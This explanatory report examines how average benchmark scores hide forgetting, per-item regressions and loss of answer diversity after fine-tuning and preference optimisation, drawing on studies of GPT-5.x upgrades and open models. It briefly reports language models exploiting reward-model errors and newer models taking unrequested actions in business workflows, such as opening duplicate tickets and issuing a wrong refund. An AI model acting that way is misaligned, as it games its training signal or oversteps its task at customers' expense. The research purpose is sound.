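# Forgetting and mode collapse that average scores hide after fine-tuning or preference optimisation

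## What an average score can hide

Forgetting and mode collapse are two kinds of damage that further training can do to a language model. A model that has forgotten something fails at a task it used to handle. A model in mode collapse may still answer well, but it gives nearly the same answer every time. Developers can overlook both because they mostly judge a new version by an average score, which pools results over many test items, tasks, users or sampled answers. That score can hold steady or rise while the model starts failing particular test items, loses whole capabilities, serves some groups of users less well, or gives less varied answers.

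### How further training changes a model

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from the probabilities it assigns to all possible next tokens. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers, and the model's behaviour on that prompt can be described as a probability distribution over its possible answers. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model. An update is any further training, or the replacement of one model version with another. Since the probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to 100%, an update that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely.

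Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest kind of further training. Developers collect prompts with example answers and adjust the model to make the tokens of those answers more probable. When the examples are instructions with responses, this is usually called instruction fine-tuning.

Preference optimisation trains a model on judgements of which of two answers is better. Its older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that a team of 40 contractors wrote for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked model answers to 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts, as a single number, how well people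 would like an answer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable.

The reward model is only a stand-in for the people who trained it, and it makes mistakes. A language model that maximises the learned reward alone may end up exploiting those mistakes, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The results can be odd: repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters are among the examples in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. RLHF therefore usually includes a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for moving away from its starting distribution. Training then maximises

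average reward − β × KL(model in training ‖ reference model)

where the reference model is usually the model as SFT left it. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To estimate it, developers sample answers from the model in training and average the logarithm of how much likelier each answer is now than under the reference model. An answer that has become ten times as likely adds about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to that average each time it comes up. The KL coefficient β sets the price. A large β holds the model near its starting point, and a small one leaves it free to chase reward.

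Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities and train directly on the preference pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly.

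Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with a program. The program might check whether the final number in a mathematics answer is correct, or whether a text obeys a stated length limit, and it typically returns 1 or 0. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and published a complete open recipe that runs SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Commercial recipes are now longer, and leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of training, according to Lambert's textbook. In each round, the model can lose something it could do before.

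The KL penalty remains the most common control in RLHF, but many RLVR recipes have dropped it. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, names GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 among the 2026 models trained without one, and argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. That seems right about exploitation, but Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty also serves to preserve the diversity of answers and prevent collapse onto single high-reward ones. A reliable checking program does not preserve diversity, since it gives the hundredth copy of a correct answer the same reward as the first.

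### How developers judge an update

The three most common measures of a model's performance are all averages. Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. Mean reward is the average score that a reward model or a checking program gives to sampled answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a human or machine judge prefers the model's answer to one from a rival or earlier model. A model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another.

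Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, give or take 3 points, but scores fell during RLHF on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original pretraining objective back into the training.

Averages across benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. The largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, averaged 76.3 over nine benchmarks after SFT and 79.0 after DPO, but its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4 to 59.9. Most of the rise in the average came from AlpacaEval 2, where the model's win rate went from 30.4 to 49.8. That works out to about 2.2 of the 2.7 points, and the average gain over the other eight benchmarks was about 0.6. RLVR then raised the MATH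 score to 67.3. Lambert and colleagues report the score on every benchmark, so the dip is visible in the full table, but a reader who saw only the average would conclude that DPO had helped more or less everywhere.

### Forgetting and mode collapse

Forgetting means that a model fails after an update at something it could do before, whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to elicit. The idea comes from research on sequential learning, in which a network learns one task after another. Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that such a network would forget only mildly, because the many small changes to its weights would mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen tested this with arithmetic in 1989. They taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one, until it got them all right, and then taught it the sums that contain a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist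 networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the new ones. Five trials later they were at 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none right.

In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount that McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because it was far worse than forgetting in people. They stress that a network can master two tasks when it learns them in alternation, so limited capacity does not explain the loss. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the network has lost the knowledge. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn old material and often found that it did so very quickly, though French reports that later work found deeper forgetting. New learning can also improve performance on earlier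 tasks, which is called backward transfer. In a language model, this means that an update turns earlier failures into successes.

Modern models still forget, and how much they forget can depend on the training method. Lambert cites an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model was trained to navigate from visual scenes using absolute directions (north, east) and then tested with relative ones (left, right). Accuracy on that test was 80.8% before training, 1.3% after SFT, and 91.8% after reinforcement learning on the same task. One experiment cannot establish how the methods compare in general, but it shows how much ability a model can lose through narrow SFT.

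Mode collapse concerns the spread of a model's answers, and the term comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN pairs a generator, which produces images for example, with a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. The generator can do well by finding a few images that the discriminator keeps accepting and producing little else. Its output then covers a few peaks, or modes, of the data and misses the rest, even if each image looks convincing. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced GANs in 2014, called this the Helvetica scenario. In language models, diversity loss is any narrowing of the range of answers that a model gives to the same prompt, and mode collapse is the severe case, in which nearly all probability falls on one or a few kinds of answer. (The similar term "model collapse" refers to something more specific, the decay that sets in when developers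 train successive models mainly on the output of earlier ones.)

### Losses that gains cancel out

Take an invented test of 1,000 questions. A model answers 700 of them correctly before an update and 720 after it. The developer reports a gain of 20 questions, or 2 percentage points. Behind that figure might lie the following counts, also invented:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
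| Right before | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The model lost 60 answers and gained 80, but the change in its average score reflects only the net gain of 20. The score would have been the same if the model had lost none and gained 20, or if it had lost 280 and gained 300, which is the most turnover that the totals before and after training allow. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) likewise notes that the aggregate shows only the net balance.

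Some of the lost answers were surely lucky guesses by the old model, and since a model can answer the same question differently on two tries, a single change from right to wrong may be chance. But luck probably doesn't explain all the losses. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines such losses, which it calls negative flips, in six updates of open-weight models. The old model's low confidence did not fully account for the flips, and the link between the two weakened as the tasks got harder.

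### A small group inside a large average

In the table above, the lost questions need have nothing in common. Suppose now that they do. In a second invented test, 5% of the items come from one group, say speakers of a particular dialect. After an update the group's accuracy falls by 20 points, while accuracy on everything else rises by 2. The average changes by

0.05 × (−20) + 0.95 × 2 = −1.0 + 1.9 = +0.9 points

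and the update looks like a modest improvement. With these proportions the group's accuracy could fall by almost 38 points before the average stopped rising. If the group supplied only 1% of the items, its accuracy could drop from 100% to zero and the average would still go up, by about 1 point.

An average over test items weights each group by its share of the test. That share often reflects which data were easy to collect, and it may not match the group's share of users or how much a wrong answer harms them. The usual remedy is to report a worst-group score, the score of the group on which the model does worst, beside the average. This requires items labelled by group. An average weights skills in the same way, so it can hide the loss of a skill that few items test.

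### Ten good answers, or one

An average score can also hide a loss of variety, even when it covers only one prompt. In an invented example, a prompt asks for a story idea and has ten possible answers, each of which a judge would rate 8 out of 10. Before an update, the model gives each answer with a probability of 10%. Afterwards, it gives the same one every time. The mean rating is 8 in both cases, and the win rate against a fixed rival doesn't change either, provided the judge finds the ten answers equally good. But two people who send the prompt now always get the same idea, whereas before the update they would have got different ideas 90% of the time.

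The average score does not show this loss of variety because the judge scores each answer alone. Detecting it requires sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing them with each other. Adding more test questions scored the same way would not help.

Training on mean reward has the same blind spot. If ten answers earn equal reward, every way of dividing the probability among them earns the same average, so nothing in the reward speaks against collapse. A KL penalty changes this. Rafailov and colleagues give the known solution of the penalised objective, in which the ideal model's probability for an answer y is proportional to

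(reference probability of y) × exp(reward of y / β)

When the rewards are equal, the exponential factor is the same for all ten answers and each keeps its 10%. But reward models rarely produce exact ties. Suppose one answer scores 0.5 higher than the other nine. Its share in the ideal solution rises from 10% to about 15% with β = 1, and to about 94% with β = 0.1. A slight preference, which may only be an error in the reward model, can therefore nearly eliminate the other answers. How much variety a KL penalty preserves depends on its coefficient. Real training may stop well short of the ideal solution, so the actual shift may be smaller.

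### When the average is the right summary

Averages still have value. Xu and Wu criticise relying on them but consider them useful summaries of overall capability. Averages are also steadier than results on single questions. On 1,000 questions at around 70% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.4 points, whereas one question asked once yields only a right or wrong answer.

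An average is the right summary when the items are interchangeable and only the total matters. A company that uses a model to sort a million letters by department, and loses one minute of work for each misrouted letter, should want an update that misroutes 60 letters the old model sorted correctly but fixes 80 that it misrouted. The letters are not interchangeable if those 60 had legal deadlines, or if most of them came from customers who write in the same minority language. Similarly, mean quality is enough for a user who needs one good answer and has no reason to care what the model tells anyone else, but it is a poor guide for a user who wants ten ideas to choose from.

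## Upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol: gains and losses on single questions

Companies that build software on a commercial language model must eventually update it, because providers shut old models down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, traced such forced moves in public code on GitHub and estimated that 82% happened only after the shutdown date. Customers who plan ahead mostly have average scores to rely on. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 Sol, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reported a record score of 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows in 55 fields. In a guide for developers, OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 models as stronger and cheaper "with minimal changes to the underlying harness", the software around the model. Customers cannot tell from either claim whether the new model still correctly answers the questions that the old one got right.

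Xu and Wu measured this for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, three successive OpenAI models. They gave each model 900 public test items, 50 times each, for 135,000 answers in all, and changed only the model's name in their requests. They then compared the models across three upgrades: 5.4 to 5.5, 5.5 to Sol, and 5.4 directly to Sol.

### From fifty answers to a verdict on one question

The test consists of 500 items from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) and all 300 prompts of IFBench, which set constraints that a program can check. An item that every model always gets right, or always gets wrong, cannot reveal a change, so Xu and Wu first tried 30 items from each of 11 candidate benchmarks. For each of the three skills, they kept the benchmark with the most items on which at least one model scored between 10% and 90%. The widely used MMLU-Pro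 had only 2 such items out of 30. Because Xu and Wu selected benchmarks this way, the shares of changed items reported below are probably higher than a company would see if most of its requests were easy for all three models.

For each item, the share of correct answers among the 50 estimates the model's pass probability. Suppose GPT-5.4 answers an item correctly 40 times out of 50 and GPT-5.5 only 25 times, so the estimate falls from 80% to 50%. To check whether luck could explain the drop, Fisher's exact test assumes that the version made no difference and that the 65 correct and 35 wrong answers were split at random into two groups of 50. A split at least this uneven would then occur about 3 times in 1,000, so the p-value is about 0.003.

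That would be convincing for one item examined alone. But 500 tests at the usual 5% threshold could flag up to 25 items, on average, where nothing had changed. Xu and Wu therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to each benchmark on each path. It ranks the items by p-value, smallest first, and finds the last item whose p-value does not exceed

5% × (rank of the item / number of items)

That item and all those ranked before it count as significant. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the significant items, at or below 5%. The invented item would count as significant if at least seven of the 100 Omni-MATH problems, itself included, had p-values no higher than its own.

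A significant change must also reach a minimum size, which Xu and Wu set at 20 percentage points. The invented item fell by 30 points, so it counts as reliably regressed. An item is "practically equivalent" if the 95% confidence interval for its change lies entirely within 20 points of zero, and "inconclusive" if it fits none of these classes. If the new model had answered the invented item correctly 32 times, the interval would run from about −33 to +1 points, and the item would be inconclusive. Fifty answers per model are rarely enough to establish a shift of less than 15 points, so lowering the minimum to 10 points barely changed the results, and the method can miss many smaller losses.

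Xu and Wu also ran a permutation check on the whole procedure. For each item, they pooled the 100 answers from two models, randomly reassigned the two version labels, and classified all the items again. In 1,000 repetitions, the 95th percentile of the share of "reliably changed" items was 0.0% for every benchmark on every path. This result was close to guaranteed, because when no item has truly changed, the false-discovery control already limits the chance of even one false alarm per benchmark to about 5%. The check confirms that the procedure works as designed, but not that every flagged item in the real data truly changed. The 5% false-discovery limit would still allow roughly 23 false alarms among the 457 changes that Xu and Wu report.

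### Gains and losses on every path

Reliable gains and reliable losses occurred together on every benchmark and every path. The averages below use the strict scoring rule for IFBench.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Items reliably improved | Items reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
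| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every average score rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but some individual questions got worse. On Omni-MATH hard, the score rose 7.3 points, with GPT-5.5 solving 17 problems more reliably and 6 less reliably. On IFBench, 34 prompts improved and 25 got worse, for a net gain of 1.9 points. A paired test on the net change would not have revealed those 25 prompts, because it tests only whether the average moved. Averages can also hide gains. The IFBench score fell from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but 20 prompts reliably improved.

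The direct comparison between 5.4 and Sol reuses the answers from the two step-by-step comparisons, so it is not an independent experiment. It does show that some changes cancelled out. On Omni-MATH hard, 23 problems changed reliably in the first step and 24 in the second, but only 15 changed reliably between 5.4 and Sol. Because the three comparisons share answers, the total of 457 reliable changes counts many items more than once.

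OpenAI's changes to the training are unknown, so this evidence cannot show whether fine-tuning or preference optimisation caused the losses on particular items. The losses may also not reflect reduced ability. Xu and Wu set the reasoning effort to "medium" for all three models, but the average output on Omni-MATH hard fell from 7,653 tokens with GPT-5.4 to 3,705 with GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 may have failed some problems that it could have solved with longer reasoning. Xu and Wu also queried the models one after another, from 30 July to 13 August 2026. A temporary change on OpenAI's servers during that time could look like a difference between versions, and shuffling the labels would not reveal it.

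Most of the subject groups are too small to show whether losses are concentrated in particular subjects. Economics, with 17 questions, is among the larger ones. On the six law questions in the SuperGPQA sample, accuracy rose by 24.0 points from 5.4 to 5.5 and then fell by 6.0. On four questions about military science, it fell by 27.5 points and then rose by 16.0. In groups this small, one or two questions can change the average a lot. Asking each question 50 times does not solve this, because the 300 law answers still cover only six questions. On the 180 science questions, the average moved by 0.6 points or less at each step.

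### Wrong format or wrong answer

IFBench's official checking program can score the same answer strictly or loosely. Loose scoring repeats each check after removing some surface formatting. For example, if a prompt requires the answer to begin with a particular word and the model puts that word in bold, the text begins with an asterisk. A strict check could fail this answer where a loose one would accept it.

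From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the average score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 under loose scoring. According to the counts in Xu and Wu's appendix, Sol gave 585 fewer strictly correct answers than GPT-5.5, out of 15,000 per model. Format failures rose by 581, while answers that were wrong under both rules rose by only 6 and refusals fell by 2. On average, Sol met the substance of the constraints about as often as GPT-5.5 did, but it more often presented the answer in a form that the strict program rejected.

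A person reading the answers might never notice a formatting error, but a program that expects an exact format would stop working. To the program's owner, that failure is as real as a wrong answer, which is why Xu and Wu treat the strict score as primary. Format and ability are also harder to separate on an instruction-following test than in mathematics, because producing the requested format is part of the skill. The 0.04-point change under loose scoring is a net figure, and it may hide prompts that got better and others that got worse, since Xu and Wu classify individual items only under strict scoring.

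Losses on the same upgrade also appeared in office work, where formatting explains little. *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, a July 2026 report by Toloka, which sells model evaluations, covers 711 private business workflows in which a model had to leave a database in exactly the right final state. Each model attempted each workflow five times. The average success rate rose 3.0 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, then fell 3.7 points with Sol at medium effort. Sol nevertheless beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public tests of similar skills.

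Toloka then examined every workflow that GPT-5.5 had completed at least four times out of five and a GPT-5.6 model at most once. It found 123 such cases across comparisons with Sol and the smaller Terra, against 30 in the opposite direction. In about 70 of the 123, the newer model had taken extra actions, such as opening a duplicate ticket, or written a wrong value. In one case it correctly excluded a non-refundable $35 fee when calculating that a customer was owed $662, but then refunded $697. The newer model failed to find the relevant information in only three or four cases. Toloka has a commercial interest in showing that customers need their own tests, and it used another language model to review the cases. It collected the GPT-5.5 results in April and May and the GPT-5.6 results in July, so it cannot rule out that something besides the model had changed. Still, the pattern suggests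 that some losses are in how a model acts on the information it has, which a test of knowledge would not measure.

### Why one answer per question is not enough

The quickest way to look for lost answers is to ask both models each question once and list the questions that went from right to wrong. This would usually miss the loss on the invented item above. The old model answers it correctly 80% of the time and the new one 50% of the time, so a single pair of answers goes from right to wrong with a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The item would appear to have improved in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of cases and to be unchanged in the other 50%.

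Xu and Wu's data show much the same pattern. They drew one of the 50 answers at random for each item and model and compared the resulting flips with their full classification. Of 202 reliable regressions, 87 appeared as flips from correct to incorrect, 105 showed no change, and 10 looked like improvements. The single draws produced 175 flips from correct to incorrect in total, and only those 87, or half, were reliable regressions. Another 26 were on items that Xu and Wu class as practically equivalent, 54 were on inconclusive items, and 8 were on items that had reliably improved.

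Single draws also distorted the average change. On IFBench, they showed 42 gains and 19 losses from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, a net rise of 7.7 points, whereas the full set of answers gives a rise of 1.9. Xu and Wu also say that single draws recover none of their 457 reliable changes, but this was inevitable because Fisher's test can never reach significance with one answer per model.

Collecting fifty answers per item is expensive, and earlier work used ten. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested small open-weight models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, asking each question ten times. The average score rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. To judge single items, Cacioli used the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error. The index divides an item's change by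 the standard error of the difference, and a value above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as reliable. On this measure, 11.0% of items improved and 10.3% deteriorated for Llama, compared with 15.3% and 12.7% for Qwen.

These shares resemble those for the GPT models, but the evidence is weaker. Cacioli estimates a single standard error for each pair of models from all the items, including the many that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. This standard error is so small that a shift of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But a model with a constant 50% chance of answering an item correctly would shift by at least that much between two sets of ten answers about half the time.

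Cacioli's permutation check doesn't settle the matter either. For Qwen, 254 items deteriorated, which is within the range expected from shuffled version labels (95th percentile: 299). But the check appears to have swapped each item's whole block of ten answers between the two versions, which can reverse the direction of a change but can't remove it. With 560 changed items, random swaps alone would put the 95th percentile at about 299, matching the reported figure. If so, the check tests only whether gains outnumbered losses. For Llama, the check is hard to interpret because Cacioli gives two incompatible totals of changed items, 426 and 591. The size of the shifts is better evidence that many changes were real. Among the Qwen items that changed reliably, the median shift was nine answers in ten, which would hardly ever happen by chance on an item that had not changed. The losses also clustered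 by subject, in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen, with 500 questions in each.

Cacioli also compared these results for Llama with greedy answers, where the model always picks its most probable next token. Greedy scoring missed 179 of the 425 reliably changed items (42%). Of the 329 items it flagged as changed, 83 (25%) showed no reliable change. Those 83 are only about 5% of the nearly 1,600 unchanged items, although Cacioli, like Xu and Wu, describes the 25% as the share of unchanged items that greedy scoring falsely flags.

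### Negative flips and attempts to prevent them

Researchers in image recognition were counting lost answers before chatbots became common. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) called them "negative flips". In its simplest example, two networks had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other would lose correct answers on 5.2% of the images and gain them on another 5.2%. So a developer who trains a model afresh can expect to lose some correct answers and gain others, even if the new training is no worse.

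Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as a share of all test samples, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* defines it as a share of the samples that the old model got right, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. In the invented 1,000-question test described earlier, the update lost 60 of the old model's 700 correct answers, which is a rate of 6.0% by the first definition and 8.6% by the second.

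To reduce the flips, Yan and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulls the new model's outputs towards the old model's, with extra weight on images that the old model classified correctly. When they retrained the same network design on ImageNet, the flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, studied the problem in language models adapted to particular tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 identically on the multiple-choice benchmark HellaSwag. Accuracy was almost the same, at 72.74% and 72.91%, but on 10.27% of the items the newer model was wrong where the older one had been right (a negative flip). To reduce these flips, they trained a compatibility adapter, a small set of additional weights on top of the new model. The adapter learns from the new model's output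 wherever it already predicts the correct next token, and from the old model's output elsewhere. Here it cut negative flips by about 40%, to 6.10%, and raised accuracy to 79.53%. Part of the reduction may come from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to lose an answer. The method reduced flips much less on most updates that brought a large gain in accuracy, and on HellaSwag the flips from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 rose slightly.

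Later work has applied the measure to other parts of AI systems. *RAGFlip* (2026) applies it to search components, where a new retriever can do better on average but worse on particular queries. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses it to limit how many correct answers a system may lose when it gains the option to decline. In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a science of AI evaluation needs data on single items. Xu and Wu have released their full archive of answers.

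Customers of a commercial model can use few of these remedies, because they cannot add a term to OpenAI's training objective or attach an adapter to a model whose weights they don't have. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tests sending a question back to the old model when certain signals indicate a high risk of a negative flip. The best signal varied with the task. The new model's confidence worked well on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while measures of how far the update had shifted the probabilities more often helped on harder mathematics and code. But these signals require access to the models' internal values, and the approach stops working once the provider retires the old model. Customers can still test their own prompts repeatedly on both versions while both are running. Few seem to do so. In Kim's sample, only 4.5%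 of the messages developers attached to their changes mention an evaluation or a regression test.

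## Which facts thirty open models lost in post-training

Comparisons between OpenAI's models cannot link a lost answer to a kind of training, but developers of open-weight models often publish the versions from before and after a training stage. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) used about 30 such pairs to look for this link in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They use "post-training" to mean everything that follows pretraining. They tested both models of each pair on 12 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, divided into close to 100 subject areas. They also included six sets of mathematics problems with free-form answers, and ran every test at least three times. They treat facts as not interchangeable, since knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

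### Correcting for lucky guesses

Harmon and colleagues define forgetting (F) and backward transfer (BT) as shares of all test items:

F = items right before and wrong after / all items

BT = items wrong before and right after / all items

F is the same quantity as Yan and colleagues' negative flip rate. In the invented 1,000-question test, F is 6% and BT is 8%, so the average rises by 2 points.

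Guessing inflates both figures, because a lucky guess before training can become an unlucky one afterwards. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. Random picks are wrong k − 1 times for each time they are right, so the wrong answers reveal the number of lucky ones:

lucky guesses = (1 − accuracy) / (k − 1)

If a model scores 80% on four-option questions, the 20% it gets wrong imply that another 6.7% were lucky guesses. That leaves 73.3% answered correctly without guessing, which is therefore the most the model can forget.

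The last step estimates how many items flip by luck alone. Harmon and colleagues multiply the lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers afterwards, and subtract the product from F:

corrected F = F − (lucky guesses before) × (1 − accuracy after)

If the result is negative, they set it to zero. The BT correction mirrors this one and subtracts the same amount, so the difference between the two corrected figures normally still equals the change in average accuracy.

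### How well the correction works

In the first version of their paper, from October 2025, Harmon and colleagues illustrated the formula with a fall from 80% to 70% on four-option questions. They put raw forgetting at 10%, which means the model gained no items, and corrected forgetting at "about 6%". But the formula subtracts 6.7% × 30% = 2%, which leaves 8%. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 repeats the error, though it is only in an illustration and need not affect the results.

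A second problem does affect them. Suppose that training changes nothing, accuracy is 80% both times, and the model guesses on the same 26.7% of items before and after. Each of these items has a 1/4 × 3/4 chance of a right guess followed by a wrong one, so 5% of all items flip from right to wrong by luck. The formula multiplies the 6.7% of items guessed correctly by the average error rate of 20%, so it subtracts only 1.3%. The remaining 3.7 points would count as forgetting, and another 3.7 as backward transfer. The 20% rate is too low for the lucky guesses because the model doesn't know these items and gets them wrong 75% of the time.

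For unchanged accuracy on four-option questions, the formula leaves an excess of

(1 − accuracy) / 4 − (1 − accuracy)² / 3

This peaks at 4.7 points when accuracy is 62.5%. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting below 10% low, from 10% to 20% moderate, and above 20% high. Luck could therefore account for half or more of many "low" values, but for much less of the high ones.

The real excess is probably smaller, because models often repeat the same wrong answer instead of guessing at random, and this produces no flip. INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect trained further from QwQ-32B, gives a rough idea of the noise, since Harmon and colleagues suspect that this training barely changed the model. At its accuracy, completely random guessing would produce about 3.1 points of false forgetting, but they measured 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. Smaller models may be noisier.

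Harmon and colleagues also tried a stricter count that includes only items where two runs of each model agree. In the example above, luck would produce only about 1% forgetting under this count. The stricter count gave much the same overall pattern as the corrected F. The comparisons between models and subjects therefore seem more reliable than the exact levels, and differences of two or three points deserve little weight.

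### Losses by type of training

The table gives corrected totals in percent of test items, with the lowest and highest value where a row covers several models. (In model names, 7B means 7 billion parameters.)

| Further training | Models | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
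| Instruction tuning of general models | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B; Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7–10.8 | 8.2–11.4 |
| Instruction tuning of code models | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 8.4–13.0 | 7.4–9.3 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ-32B; three DeepSeek-R1 distillations | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1, 7B to 32B; LIMO v1 and v2, 32B | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
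| The same with much data | INTELLECT-2; three OpenThinker models | 1.3–12.6 | 1.4–9.7 |
| The same with much data from one field | OpenCodeReasoner 7B and 14B; OpenMath2 8B | 14.9–28.8 | 4.2–6.7 |

Instruction tuning is the clearest example of an average score hiding losses. Qwen2.5 14B lost 8.0% of the items and gained 8.9%, so its average score rose by less than a point.

The heaviest losses followed training on a narrow range of data, but they were partly due to format. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. The OpenCodeReasoner models gave a number where the test required a letter, or placed the answer inside Python code. Harmon and colleagues used a second language model to extract such answers, which mainly reduced the outliers. They list OpenMath2 among the models trained from an instruction-tuned one, but its ceilings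 match those of the Llama 3.1 base model, so they probably compared it with that model.

Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, whereas in Chu and colleagues' navigation experiment SFT destroyed an ability that reinforcement learning improved. The two results are compatible if the data matter more than the method. Harmon and colleagues interpret their result this way because models trained on a mixture of subjects generally forgot less than those trained on code or mathematics alone. The released models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

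### Losses in culture and knowledge, gains in mathematics and logic

During instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B lost more items than it gained in the "Culture" group (25.3% lost, 3.9% gained) and in "Knowledge" (20.6% lost, 10.8% gained). It gained more than it lost in multiple-choice mathematics (7.3% lost, 19.3% gained) and logic (10.9% lost, 17.0% gained). Reasoning training widened the contrast between mathematics and Culture. QwQ-32B lost 1.1% of the free-answer mathematics problems and gained 54.8%, but in Culture it lost 15.7% and gained 2.9%.

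The Culture and Knowledge groups cover less than their names imply, so their results are weak evidence that models trade facts for reasoning. Culture consists of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests: judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and recommending a film. Knowledge combines two general sections of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with children's stories and an exercise in counting objects. Most of the history, geography, law and religion is in the "Liberal Arts" group, which draws on 19 MMLU subjects. With instruction tuning, Llama lost 7.6% of the items in that group and gained 9.8%.

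The prompts also differed. Base models saw several worked examples before each question, because they otherwise tend to answer in the wrong form, while instruction-tuned models got only instructions. On a task such as judging plausibility, the examples also show what counts as plausible, so a tuned model may have scored lower because it lacked them, not because it forgot a fact. The mathematics gains have a similar weakness, since the base models answered MMLU directly while the tuned models first reasoned in writing.

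In comparisons where both models got the same kind of prompt, however, all five models that received a little reasoning training after instruction tuning gained more in Knowledge than they lost. For example, s1.1 32B gained 11.3% and lost 2.3%. In Culture, the three s1.1 models lost more than they gained, but both LIMO models gained more than they lost. Either the prompts caused much of the earlier Knowledge loss, or reasoning training recovered answers that instruction tuning had made harder to elicit.

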